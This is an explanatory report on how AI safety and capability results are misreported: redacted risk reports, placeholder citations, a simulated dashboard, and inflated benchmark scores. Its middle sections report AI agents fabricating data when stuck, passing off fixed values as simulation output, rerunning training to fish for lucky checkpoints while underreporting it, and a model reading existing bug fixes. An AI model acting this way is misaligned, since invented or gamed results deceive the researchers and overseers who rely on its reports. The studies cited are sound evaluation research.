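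Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That could be a safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders can't easily separate the two. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave the unredacted text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. This gives readers some protection against a company hiding embarrassing results in the name of security, though they still have to trust the reviewers' judgement.

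Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on such judgement for long. She argues that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider can clearly verify or falsify, and that the field can't develop safety standards from opaque opinions. Her objection applies even when the reviewers are honest and well informed. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had seen some non-public information, so the public would have had even less with which to check the argument.

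### When a name covers more than the test

Readers can easily miss some gaps because a report's title seems to cover them. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a "Safety Index" on 1 December. The index combines five tests of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A high score therefore means that a model distinguishes the two well for the kinds of harm in the tests.

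The launch page discloses this. Its opening sentence describes the index as a measure of refusals and harmless answers, and the page calls the current version a starting point. It also lists 15 examples of risks from a broader classification. The index covers four of them: cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. The page marks the other 11, including disclosure of personal data, deception, sycophancy and bias, as "future scope".

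Artificial Analysis had sensible reasons to begin with so few harms. It chose ones that almost everyone condemns and left out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. A narrower test with clear answers may be more reliable than a broad one that depends on disputed opinions. Models also earn credit for answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

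Even so, the index leaves out the kind of danger described in the page's introduction, which refers to recent incidents in which models pursued goals persistently and caused harmful side effects. Those models did harm by acting, but the index mostly measures whether a model refuses a request. Malicious use of tools is among the risks marked for later. Alt's robot tests showed that a model that is safe in chat can be unsafe when it acts, so a good refusal score would be a poor guide to the risk of such incidents.

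The scores also cover different kinds of system. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' services, but ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, since a determined attacker could do the same. Like CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, these tests are more useful for judging what attackers can obtain than for choosing between hosted services.

The index could help the buyer of the customer-service assistant rule out a model that readily explains how to build a weapon, but it does not measure how the assistant handles customers' addresses. Calling it a "refusal index" would make that limit clear to people who see only the name and the ranking.

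### What to infer from silence

In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed why a buyer should often treat a seller's silence as bad news. In a simple example, a product comes in five equally common grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each seller knows the grade of their product and can prove it at no cost, but can't lie about it. Buyers pay according to the grade they expect.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect the average grade, 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better by disclosing. Buyers would then know that the remaining sellers had grades of 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would disclose too. The remaining average would fall to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would disclose. Only sellers with a 1 would gain nothing from disclosing. A buyer who follows this reasoning to the end should assume that a silent seller has the worst product.

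Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this reasoning in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or show nothing, but could not report a false number. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was high. Senders usually showed high numbers and often hid low ones. When senders showed nothing, the guessers were suspicious, but not enough, and on average they guessed too high.

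Senders gained by hiding low numbers because guessers overestimated the hidden ones. If senders show every 3, 4 and 5 and hide every 1 and 2, the hidden numbers average 1.5. A guesser who assumes 2 gives someone hiding a 1 one point more than they would get by showing it. Guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing. Buyers of AI products rarely get such prompt feedback, because a privacy failure may take months to appear or may never become public.

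In the laboratory game, every sender knew the number and could freely reveal it, and the guessers knew this, so there were few innocent reasons to stay silent. An AI developer that doesn't publish a result may never have run the test, may have had no conclusive result, or may be protecting information that would help an attacker. Milgrom's conclusion applies most strongly when readers know that the developer has a clear result and could publish it safely.

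An invented example shows how much this matters. A buyer thinks the assistant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe with customers' addresses. A privacy test would pass 95% of safe assistants and 20% of unsafe ones, and companies publish only passes. If the buyer then finds no privacy result in the report, the probability that the assistant is safe depends on how likely the company was to run the test:

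| Probability that the company ran the test | Probability that the assistant is safe, given no published result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 100% | 6% |

A buyer can infer almost nothing from a missing privacy test result when few companies run the test. When every company runs it, only those whose assistants failed withhold the result, so a missing result is as bad a sign as a published failure. A buyer can therefore learn a lot by asking whether a company ran a privacy test, even if the company won't disclose the score.

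The same figures show a drawback of punishing silence. If a company expects to fail a test, openly declining to run it would leave a fully informed buyer at 50%, while running it and hiding the failure would leave that buyer at 6%. The company might therefore not test at all, and then neither it nor its customers would find the fault. For serious risks, a buyer or regulator can prevent this by requiring the test before the product goes into use.

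## How placeholder and synthetic results come to be cited

Some published results are placeholders, and others are synthetic. A *placeholder result* is a figure or reference that someone inserts to show what a document should look like, and it is not based on any measurement. A *synthetic result* is a figure computed from generated or simulated inputs, which may or may not involve a real model. Both have legitimate uses, such as showing authors how to format a reference or giving developers something to display in a new dashboard.

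Readers can mistake a placeholder or synthetic result for a real one when someone has copied it without the label that identifies it. That label is often in the instructions around the example, at the top of a web page or in the methods section of a paper. A database or search engine indexes the unlabeled copy, and later readers find it among genuine entries and cite it. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The two best-documented cases come from academic publishing.

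### A reference with no article behind it

For years, the academic publisher Elsevier showed authors how to format references with an invented example, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, supposedly published in 2000 in volume 163 of the Journal of Science Communications. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics, noticed it because he had once had a colleague named van de Geer. He could find neither the article nor the journal. An Italian journal had almost the same name, but it started only in 2002.

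*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) reports that 398 publications in the Web of Science, a major citation database, cited a paper by Van der Geer that does not exist. Nearly 90% were conference papers, and nearly two-thirds of those had appeared in Procedia, a series that Elsevier publishes but whose papers the conference organisers select. Harzing found the explanation in a conference's submission template, a complete sample paper whose text authors were supposed to replace with their own. Its reference list contained the Van der Geer paper as an example. Some authors had apparently kept the example as a model while they typed their references, then forgotten to delete it.

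This does not explain every case, since about 40 of the citing papers had appeared in well-established journals. Harzing also looked at the 20 most-cited papers in the set and could read 12 of them. In three, the reference was in the list but not cited in the text, as one would expect with a leftover. In another, it was in neither the text nor the list. In the other eight, it was cited in support of a specific statement on an unrelated subject. Harzing suspects that numbered references caused this, perhaps combined with a software bug. If a leftover example stays at the top of a numbered list, it becomes reference 1, and a "[1]" that the author meant for another paper points to it. Authors and editors who see only the number are unlikely to notice.

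Retraction Watch, which reports on errors and misconduct in science, contacted several researchers who had cited the article. All of them said that citing it was some kind of mistake. One asked the publisher for a correction, and the publisher agreed.

The citations continued despite the publicity. Harzing's follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), reported more than 500 in total. The yearly number had fallen, largely because Elsevier had closed the two Procedia series that produced most of the citations, but the number from journal articles had not. Harzing could read 11 of the 19 journal articles from 2018 and 2019, and eight of those 11 used the reference to support an unrelated claim. By then, Elsevier had changed only the year in its example, from 2000 to 2010.

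The error was rare, affecting less than 0.5% of nearly 85,000 Procedia papers. It did little harm because no paper's argument depended on a reference about how to write articles. AI writing tools can now invent references without any template. *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (Veerbeek, 2026) reports 748 references to non-existent works in 208 articles by researchers at Dutch universities. About one in 550 articles since 2023 had such a reference, rising to one in 200 in the most recent period. An analysis by Nature's news team suggests that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 probably contain invalid references generated by AI.

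### A disease that existed only in preprints

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania to show her students how information gets into chatbots. Her team published two blog posts and two *preprints*, papers that authors post online before peer review. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes planting clues that the papers were fake, such as a lead author whose name translates as "the Lying Loser" and a funder called the Sideshow Bob Foundation. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, at least one preprint also stated that the entire paper was made up.

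Neither abstract said that the work was made up. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) reported in its abstract that the disease affected about 1 in 90,000 people and that software could detect it with 92% accuracy. The other preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), described in its abstract a randomised trial in which blue light darkened the skin around people's eyes (p < 0.001). The word "made-up" appeared only in the body of the paper, starting with the description of the participants.

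That abstract included two impossible details that an informed reader could spot. It reported a stronger effect in people with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", but the Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI. It also gave the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red.

Chatbots soon repeated the invention. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some answers came after a user named the disease, and others after a question about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first and mentioned bixonimania after she ruled those out. She attributes this mainly to the web pages companies use to train models. But the first preprint went online on 26 April, so chatbots that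 answered that month more likely found the team's posts through a live web search. If so, a placeholder can reach a chatbot's users within days.

Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) also presented the invented disease bixonimania as real in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. While discussing screen time, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of periorbital melanosis and cited the preprint about the trial. This gave the disease a peer-reviewed source, which Osmanovic Thunström believes made chatbots treat it as more credible, though she gives no measurements.

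The journal Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The retraction notice gave the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. Eleven days later, the preprint server withdrew the trial preprint, which had been online for nearly two years. The withdrawal notice cited "fabricated and non-authentic content".

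Unlike Elsevier's example, bixonimania was invented to see whether it would spread, so it can't show how often this happens by accident. It does show that a label in the body of a document gives little protection when people and software rely on the abstract.

### A simulated model with a real-looking pass rate

The same separation could easily happen with an AI test. A public demo of evalpipe (2026), an evaluation harness, shows a run from 13 July 2026 on 40 general-knowledge questions, with the tag "simulated" beside the run's name. Below it, the dashboard shows a pass rate of 72.5% and a 95% interval of 57.2% to 83.9%, with a note that "the true rate likely sits in this range".

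A script appears to have produced the answers from the answer key. All 29 passing answers match the expected ones word for word. Five of the 11 failing answers are the expected ones with words missing, such as "Einstein the of" for the author of general relativity. The other six are stock replies like "I do not have enough information to answer that question."

The interval is correct arithmetic. The Wilson score interval, a standard formula for pass rates, gives the same two ends:

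(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is 29/40, *n* is 40 and *z* is 1.96, the usual value for 95%. The formula uses only the number of passes and the number of questions, so it gives the same interval whether the 29 passes came from a commercial model, a script or coin flips. The interval covers only *sampling error*, the uncertainty that comes from asking 40 questions instead of every similar one. It doesn't account for any other weakness in the test, including the possibility that no model was tested.

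The "true rate" for a script is whatever rate the developer chose, whereas for a real model it would be the model's accuracy on the wider set of questions that the test samples. Running the script on 4,000 questions with the same pass rate would only narrow the interval around the developer's choice, to about 71% to 74%. Reporting the interval could even make the figure more misleading, because a percentage with a stated uncertainty looks more careful than one without.

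The dashboard also shows a "safety" score of 1.000, which would be the most misleading figure in a sales presentation. The check looks only for blocked terms, and the questions are about things like the capital of Canada. The AI judge's grades are no more informative. It gave every failed answer at least 7 out of 10, and it gave full marks to "chemical for table" as the formula for salt. Its average grade was 8.7 for the failures and 8.9 for the perfect answers, so the judge may well be simulated too.

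evalpipe's developers labelled the run honestly, and anyone who opens the page can see the tag. A screenshot of the pass rate alone would leave it out. The dashboard also offers the results as data files, and a colleague who receives one may never see the page.

Nobody appears to have documented a case of someone citing a mock-model run as evidence that a product was safe. Such cases may be rare, but they would also be hard to detect. An outsider would need the run's log to learn whether a real model had answered the questions, and a company that discovered the mistake would have little reason to publicise it. The risk is therefore an inference from what has happened in publishing and from how testing tools display their results.

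### Agents that fill in missing data

There is much better evidence that AI agents create synthetic results and report them as real. The agent may never label these results as synthetic, so readers can mistake them for real ones even if no one leaves out a label when copying them.

Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, catalogued 28 incidents involving four AI systems they had built for climate and environmental research. When a download failed, some agents put random numbers in variables named as if they held climate-model output. Early versions also invented climate tables and cited unrelated real datasets for them. In another run, an agent could not pay for access to a data archive, so it made up the data instead.

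One of the incidents gave false reassurance about safety without any invented number. A search of a hazard database for a coastal city prone to storm surges returned "no disasters recorded for this location". The database had a gap in its coverage, but the system included the phrase in its answers, where an ordinary reader could take it to mean that the city was safe. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose the incidents to illustrate kinds of failure and warn against using them to estimate how often such failures occur.

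Agents seem to produce placeholder or synthetic results most often when they are stuck and still have to deliver something. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents try to reproduce physics papers, describes a typical sequence. The agent writes plausible simulation code, but it crashes or runs too slowly. Instead of finding the cause, the agent writes an output file in the required format using fixed values or hand-fitted curves. Someone who checks only that the file exists and has the right columns will accept it.

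Invented inputs can also produce statistically significant results. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining the results of several published trials, but the numbers from one source were in images that its tool couldn't read. The tool returned a message saying that it could not "fabricate or estimate these numbers". The agent then reconstructed them from assumptions and reported a significant effect (p = 0.047). As with the simulated dashboard, the result was precise but relied on numbers that nobody had measured. According to the study, such cases were rare, some of the inputs were genuine, and the agent had called the step a "reconstruction".

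AI agents may invent numbers less often than they attach real ones to the wrong experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each tackled 15 open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity, although on a sample of 30, a different judge passed twice as many as the first. People then checked 256 numbers from 18 papers against the agents' files. About four-fifths of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from another experiment, measure or run. The rest were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have computed a value without saving it.

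If a test harness stores demonstrations and real tests in the same folder, an agent asked to write up the company's safety tests could cite a pass rate from a mock run. Anyone who checked the number would find it in the files.

Agents can also overstate a genuine result by choosing which runs to report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a study in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training models. Both struggled and repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the method's real performance.

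The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol did not mention them in its own. After Epoch AI excluded the inflated gains and allowed for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement from a recent human invention, and Fable 5's achieved none. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or just inconsistent.

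*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the agents' code and raw model calls in two projects and found no hidden or misrepresented data. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to establish how honest agents usually are, but they show that fabrication is not inevitable.

### Safeguards and what they miss

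The simplest safeguard is to put the label where people can't easily separate it from the number. Evalpipe's developers could call the figure "simulated pass rate" in every row of the exported file and print "no model tested" across the chart. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend that each dataset have a field stating what kind of data it holds, in a form that software can check. A reviewer of one of their climate runs asked for a short warning beside every projected number, stating among other things that it came from only three models.

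A label in the file does not help when someone types "72.5%" into a slide, or when a summary omits the label and other caveats. Readers can also ignore a visible label, as they did when the bixonimania papers described their participants as made up.

An impossible value marks a result as fake wherever the number is quoted. A demo's pass rate of 940%, for example, would be hard to quote by accident. Security researchers have sometimes done something similar by publishing exploit code that deliberately doesn't work. But a medical paper's authors and reviewers missed the impossible skin types Q and Z, so the value has to look impossible to people outside the field. An AI model may even generate an explanation for the impossible value. For more than two years, a fault caused one of Kuznetsov and colleagues' systems to retrieve species lists for the wrong part of the planet. Asked about an inland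 garden, the model treated a deep-sea fish on the list as a sign that the sea was near.

Impossible values also make a demo less useful, since developers want to see how an ordinary result will look. That is why 0DIN's mock server produces a realistic report by default. Elsevier's example didn't need to be realistic, because "Author A, Author B, Title of article" would have shown the format just as well, and a copy-editor would probably have noticed it. A real article would have been a worse choice because, as Harzing points out, 400 undeserved citations can affect someone's career.

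Developers could also make the harness block reports from mock runs, or export them only with a watermark. Kuznetsov and colleagues use a similar rule for agents. Their software stops a run when it finds random numbers in variables whose names suggest model output, and it has caught real cases. They also banned synthetic substitutes, so a tool that can't reach its source must return an explicit failure and name what is missing.

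Software enforces a rule against using placeholder results more reliably than an instruction does. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a writing agent that tended to invent results when reviewers asked for new experiments, even after the researchers had told it in capital letters not to. It did this less when it had enough correct information about the experiments. But people can still take screenshots when exports are blocked, and a check for randomly generated numbers will miss values that an agent enters directly.

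Provenance fields record where each number came from, such as the run, the time and the model version. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that uses this kind of information. For each number in a paper, it works as follows:

1. Find every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the same value.
2. Compare the words around the number in the paper with the words around each entry.
3. Repeat the comparison with up to ten false values close to the real one.
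4. Certify the number only if the match is good enough and better than the match for every false value.

Checking a number against an agent's files requires comparing the words as well as the value. In one paper, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, not the result the sentence described. A simple search for the value would have accepted it, and such searches accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers in the study.

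Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, people could trace 78 to the correct result. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and people could also trace more than half of the rest, so treating "not certified" as "false" would have meant rejecting many sound results. Veerbeek had the same problem with references. Of those that the software couldn't find and people then checked by hand, fewer than one in ten were ghost references.

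A placeholder or synthetic result can also pass a provenance check. Checking that each cited work exists would have caught Van der Geer's article but not bixonimania, whose preprints were online. Likewise, evalpipe's 72.5% does come from the run that the dashboard describes. For AI tests, the most important provenance field is the one that records what answered the questions. A harness can fill it in reliably for its own built-in mock model. For a separate mock server, the harness has only the address and model name in the settings, so it will record a real product's name if the user typed one.

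## Misreported benchmark scores

In five well-known cases between December 2024 and February 2026, tests of real models produced misleading scores. Four cases involved tests of ability and one involved a test of safety, but any of the faults could occur in either kind.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

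Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" and, a few lines later, invited readers to download Maverick that day. The downloadable version was not the one that had received the rating. News coverage soon stopped distinguishing the two versions. Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models* attributed the 1417 rating to "the Llama 4 Maverick model", and its headline said Llama 4 had beaten GPT-4o and Grok 3.

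Testers noticed that Maverick did much worse elsewhere, and LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests for people to inspect. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. LMArena then added the standard version, which ranked 32nd. Many models had nearly equal scores, so the two versions may differ less in quality than the 30-place gap suggests.

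LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters (quoted in Willison, 2025), and changed its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules had not expressly forbidden customised versions and that Meta had entered the model under a name that included "Experimental". Meta told reporters that it tried out all sorts of versions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. Such setup problems may explain some of the complaints, but Maverick's rank on LMArena fell because Meta had entered a different version.

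### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. When OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said that existing models solved less than 2% of them. With "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a lot of computing power for each answer, o3 solved over 25%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that on 18 April Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, published its own result for the released model, which had solved about 10%.

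Luck in the choice of problems can't explain the difference. The score of 25% on OpenAI's 180 problems has a 95% interval of about 19% to 32%, and the score of 10% on Epoch AI's 290 problems has one of about 7% to 14%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more computing power or an easier set of problems. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test, so it couldn't tell which of these mattered.

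Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, noted that OpenAI's December announcement of o3 included two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, and was fairly sure that the public had no way to get the higher one. The lower score matched Epoch AI's result, according to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana. Most people remembered the 25%, although the lower score would have been about right.

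A different test also showed that the model had changed. In December, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI visual reasoning puzzles, had measured 76% for an early o3 with limited computing power and 88% without the limit. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% and 53% for the released o3 at its low and medium settings. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model and that customers would not get as much computing power. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had optimised it for speed, cost and everyday use. Many customers would prefer such a model, but the December scores do not apply to it.

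ARC Prize also tried the released model's high setting but received only 37 of 100 answers. The model got 82% of those right, or about 30% of the full 100 if missing answers count as failures. It tended to finish easier puzzles first, so the 82% isn't directly comparable to December's 88%. ARC Prize disclosed the figures, kept them off its leaderboard and warned people not to report them.

Readers of o3's 25% score on FrontierMath also didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the group needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known OpenAI was involved. A reader would want to know about the funding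 and access before trusting the score, though neither shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the test that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Both the 25% and the 10% therefore came from a flawed test, and only a rerun could show what o3 would score on the corrected one.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 had similar faults. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzles, as 99.99%. ARC Prize measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful scaffold and 63% with the standard one. Astra beat every other public model with either scaffold, so the higher figure ranks it correctly but overstates how well it does without special tools.

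OpenAI also changed some of Astra's figures after publishing them. The hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a security test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the lower score. It said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that its fixes were meant to reflect the models people could use. Some changes favoured its rival Anthropic, whose models scored higher on a healthcare test as a result.

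### IQuest-Coder and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs from public software projects. Its Verified version contains 500 problems that people have checked. In January 2026, IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, attracted a lot of attention by beating much larger models on SWE-bench.

A developer known as Xeophon then discovered that the test environment apparently contained each project's full history, including changes made after the bug. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that IQuest-Coder had read the existing fixes instead of working them out. METR found the same kind of reward hacking in its time-horizon tests. IQuest-Coder may have fixed other bugs by itself, but readers can't tell from a single score which fixes it worked out and which it looked up.

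OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified, said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, this was because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct fixes.

Faulty tests lower a score and memorized answers raise it, so the two errors can cancel out. Suppose a model can fix 350 of the 500 bugs without having memorized the answers. Faulty tests reject 50 of its correct fixes, but it has memorized the answers to 50 bugs that it could not have fixed. Its score is 70%, which matches its ability, even though 100 of the 500 results are wrong. A second model with the same ability but no memorized answers would score 60%.

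Companies also ran the test in different ways. For o3 and another model, OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those could have scored from about 67% to 71% on the full set. Changing the scaffold moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to The Decoder.

In this case, many companies reported scores on a public test, readers took the scores as a measure of programming skill, and the scores gradually became less informative. There was no single false announcement that someone else could correct.

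### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

Early in 2025, researchers working with the technology company Cisco randomly selected 50 harmful requests from a public collection and used an automated jailbreak to try to make DeepSeek's R1 model comply. All 50 attempts succeeded. Wired reported in its headline that DeepSeek's guardrails had failed every test of its "AI chatbot", but the article explained that the researchers had run R1 on their own machines instead of using DeepSeek's website or app.

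All 50 attacks on R1 succeeded, so by the rule of three, the lower end of a 95% interval for the attack success rate is about 94%. The test is therefore good evidence that R1 could rarely resist this jailbreak on requests like these. But 50 requests are too few for close comparisons between models. If another model resisted two of the 50 attacks, the attack success rate would be 96%, and the difference from R1 could easily be due to chance.

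The larger fault is in the wording. Cisco's test, like CAISI's later test of an updated R1, left out any filters that DeepSeek's app may have had. The result was a fair warning for a company planning to run R1 on its own servers without filters.

### Sorting the faults

The five cases contain five kinds of fault. The tester may use the *wrong version* of the model, or give it a *different budget* of computing power from the one customers get. The *test may be flawed*, the *sample may be small*, or the *wording may be over-broad*. One extra sentence next to the score could have prevented most of the misreadings:

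| Case | Main faults | Sentence that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Wrong version | "This rating is for a chat version that you cannot download, and LMArena has not yet rated the released model." |
| o3 | Wrong version, different budget | "An early version of o3 scored over 25% with more computing power than customers will get, and its other score was at most 10%." |
| IQuest-Coder | Flawed test | "We checked whether the model could see the fixes, and we excluded every run in which it did." |
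| SWE-bench Verified | Flawed test | "The model may have seen some of these problems in training, and some tests reject correct fixes." |
| DeepSeek R1 | Over-broad wording, small sample | "We attacked our own copy of R1 with 50 requests and did not test DeepSeek's app." |

Meta, OpenAI and Cisco's researchers already had the information they needed for their sentences. IQuest-Coder's developers would have had to look for the problem first, and a standard requirement to state how testers checked for copied answers might have made them do so. A company could not have written the second half of the SWE-bench Verified sentence without auditing the tests as OpenAI did.

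Some of these faults are easier to correct than others. If a score comes from the wrong version but the report clearly identifies that version, someone can test the right one, as LMArena did within a week. A flawed test is harder to correct because it can spoil every score published on it.

### Deception or error

The evidence of deliberate misrepresentation is strongest for Llama 4. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as adding that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", which describes a deliberate choice. But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his knowledge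 may have been second-hand. He was also leaving after open disagreements with the company. Meta had denied boosting its scores artificially, and its announcement did include the word "experimental". The record therefore supports the charge that Meta chose a flattering version and gave readers too little warning, but not the charge that it invented the 1417 score.

The case against OpenAI over o3 is weaker, since Chen mentioned the unusual settings aloud and the company published the lower score. OpenAI still chose to emphasise a result that customers could not reproduce. Nothing in the published accounts shows that IQuest-Coder's developers knew about the fixes in the test environment. No deception was needed for SWE-bench Verified to become less useful. It was mainly a headline that made Cisco's result misleading.

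*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) argues that exaggerated claims are often honest mistakes, because it is hard to know how well models perform. In March 2024, for example, Anthropic compared its new Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. OpenAI's current model at the time, GPT-4 Turbo, did better than Opus on more than half of the tests they had both taken. Chan does not accuse Anthropic of dishonesty, because it used OpenAI's own published figures and mentioned higher ones in a footnote, but readers who relied on the main comparison would still have been misled. Rules against mislabelled results, such as those in computer benchmarking, can deal with cases like this without proof of intent.

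### How often developers inflate their scores

Five notorious cases can't show how common misreporting is. Epoch AI made a more systematic check by comparing the scores of eight leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results for the same models:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
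| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. Meta's reported GPQA score for Maverick was close to an independent tester's result, even though Meta's leaderboard rating for the model misled people that same month.

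The check would have missed small exaggerations. Epoch AI's scores are uncertain enough that a developer's figure had to be roughly 4 to 6 points too high, depending on the model, for the difference to count as significant. Six of the seven companies that reported their own scores gave a higher figure than Epoch AI's. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used an outside one that the company endorsed. Assuming Epoch AI's margins of error are accurate, the seven self-reported scores were on average 1.1 points too high, with a 95% interval from 0.9 points too low to 3.1 too high. The data are therefore consistent with both complete honesty and routine exaggeration by a point or two, but they make an average exaggeration of 10 points very unlikely.

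This seems to conflict with Reuel and colleagues' collection, where scores disagreed within about half of the groups of comparable scores. The most likely explanation is that the collection covers many kinds of test, while GPQA is a short multiple-choice exam that leaves testers fewer decisions to make. The Decoder reports that even on GPQA, one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. Another model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% through some hosting services and below 40% through others. A customer of one of the worse services could get much poorer performance than they would expect from the published score, even if that score is accurate.

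Epoch AI's check covers one model per company and one benchmark, and it tests only whether someone else can reproduce a number.

### Which scores companies choose to show

A company can mislead readers with accurate scores by publishing only the flattering ones. Suppose two models are equally good, and each of ten benchmarks is as likely to favour one as the other. A given model has about an 83% chance of winning on at least four of them, so its developer could usually publish a table of four benchmarks showing only wins.

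*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that 11 major developers highlighted in their announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A buyer comparing two models would often find few scores in common.

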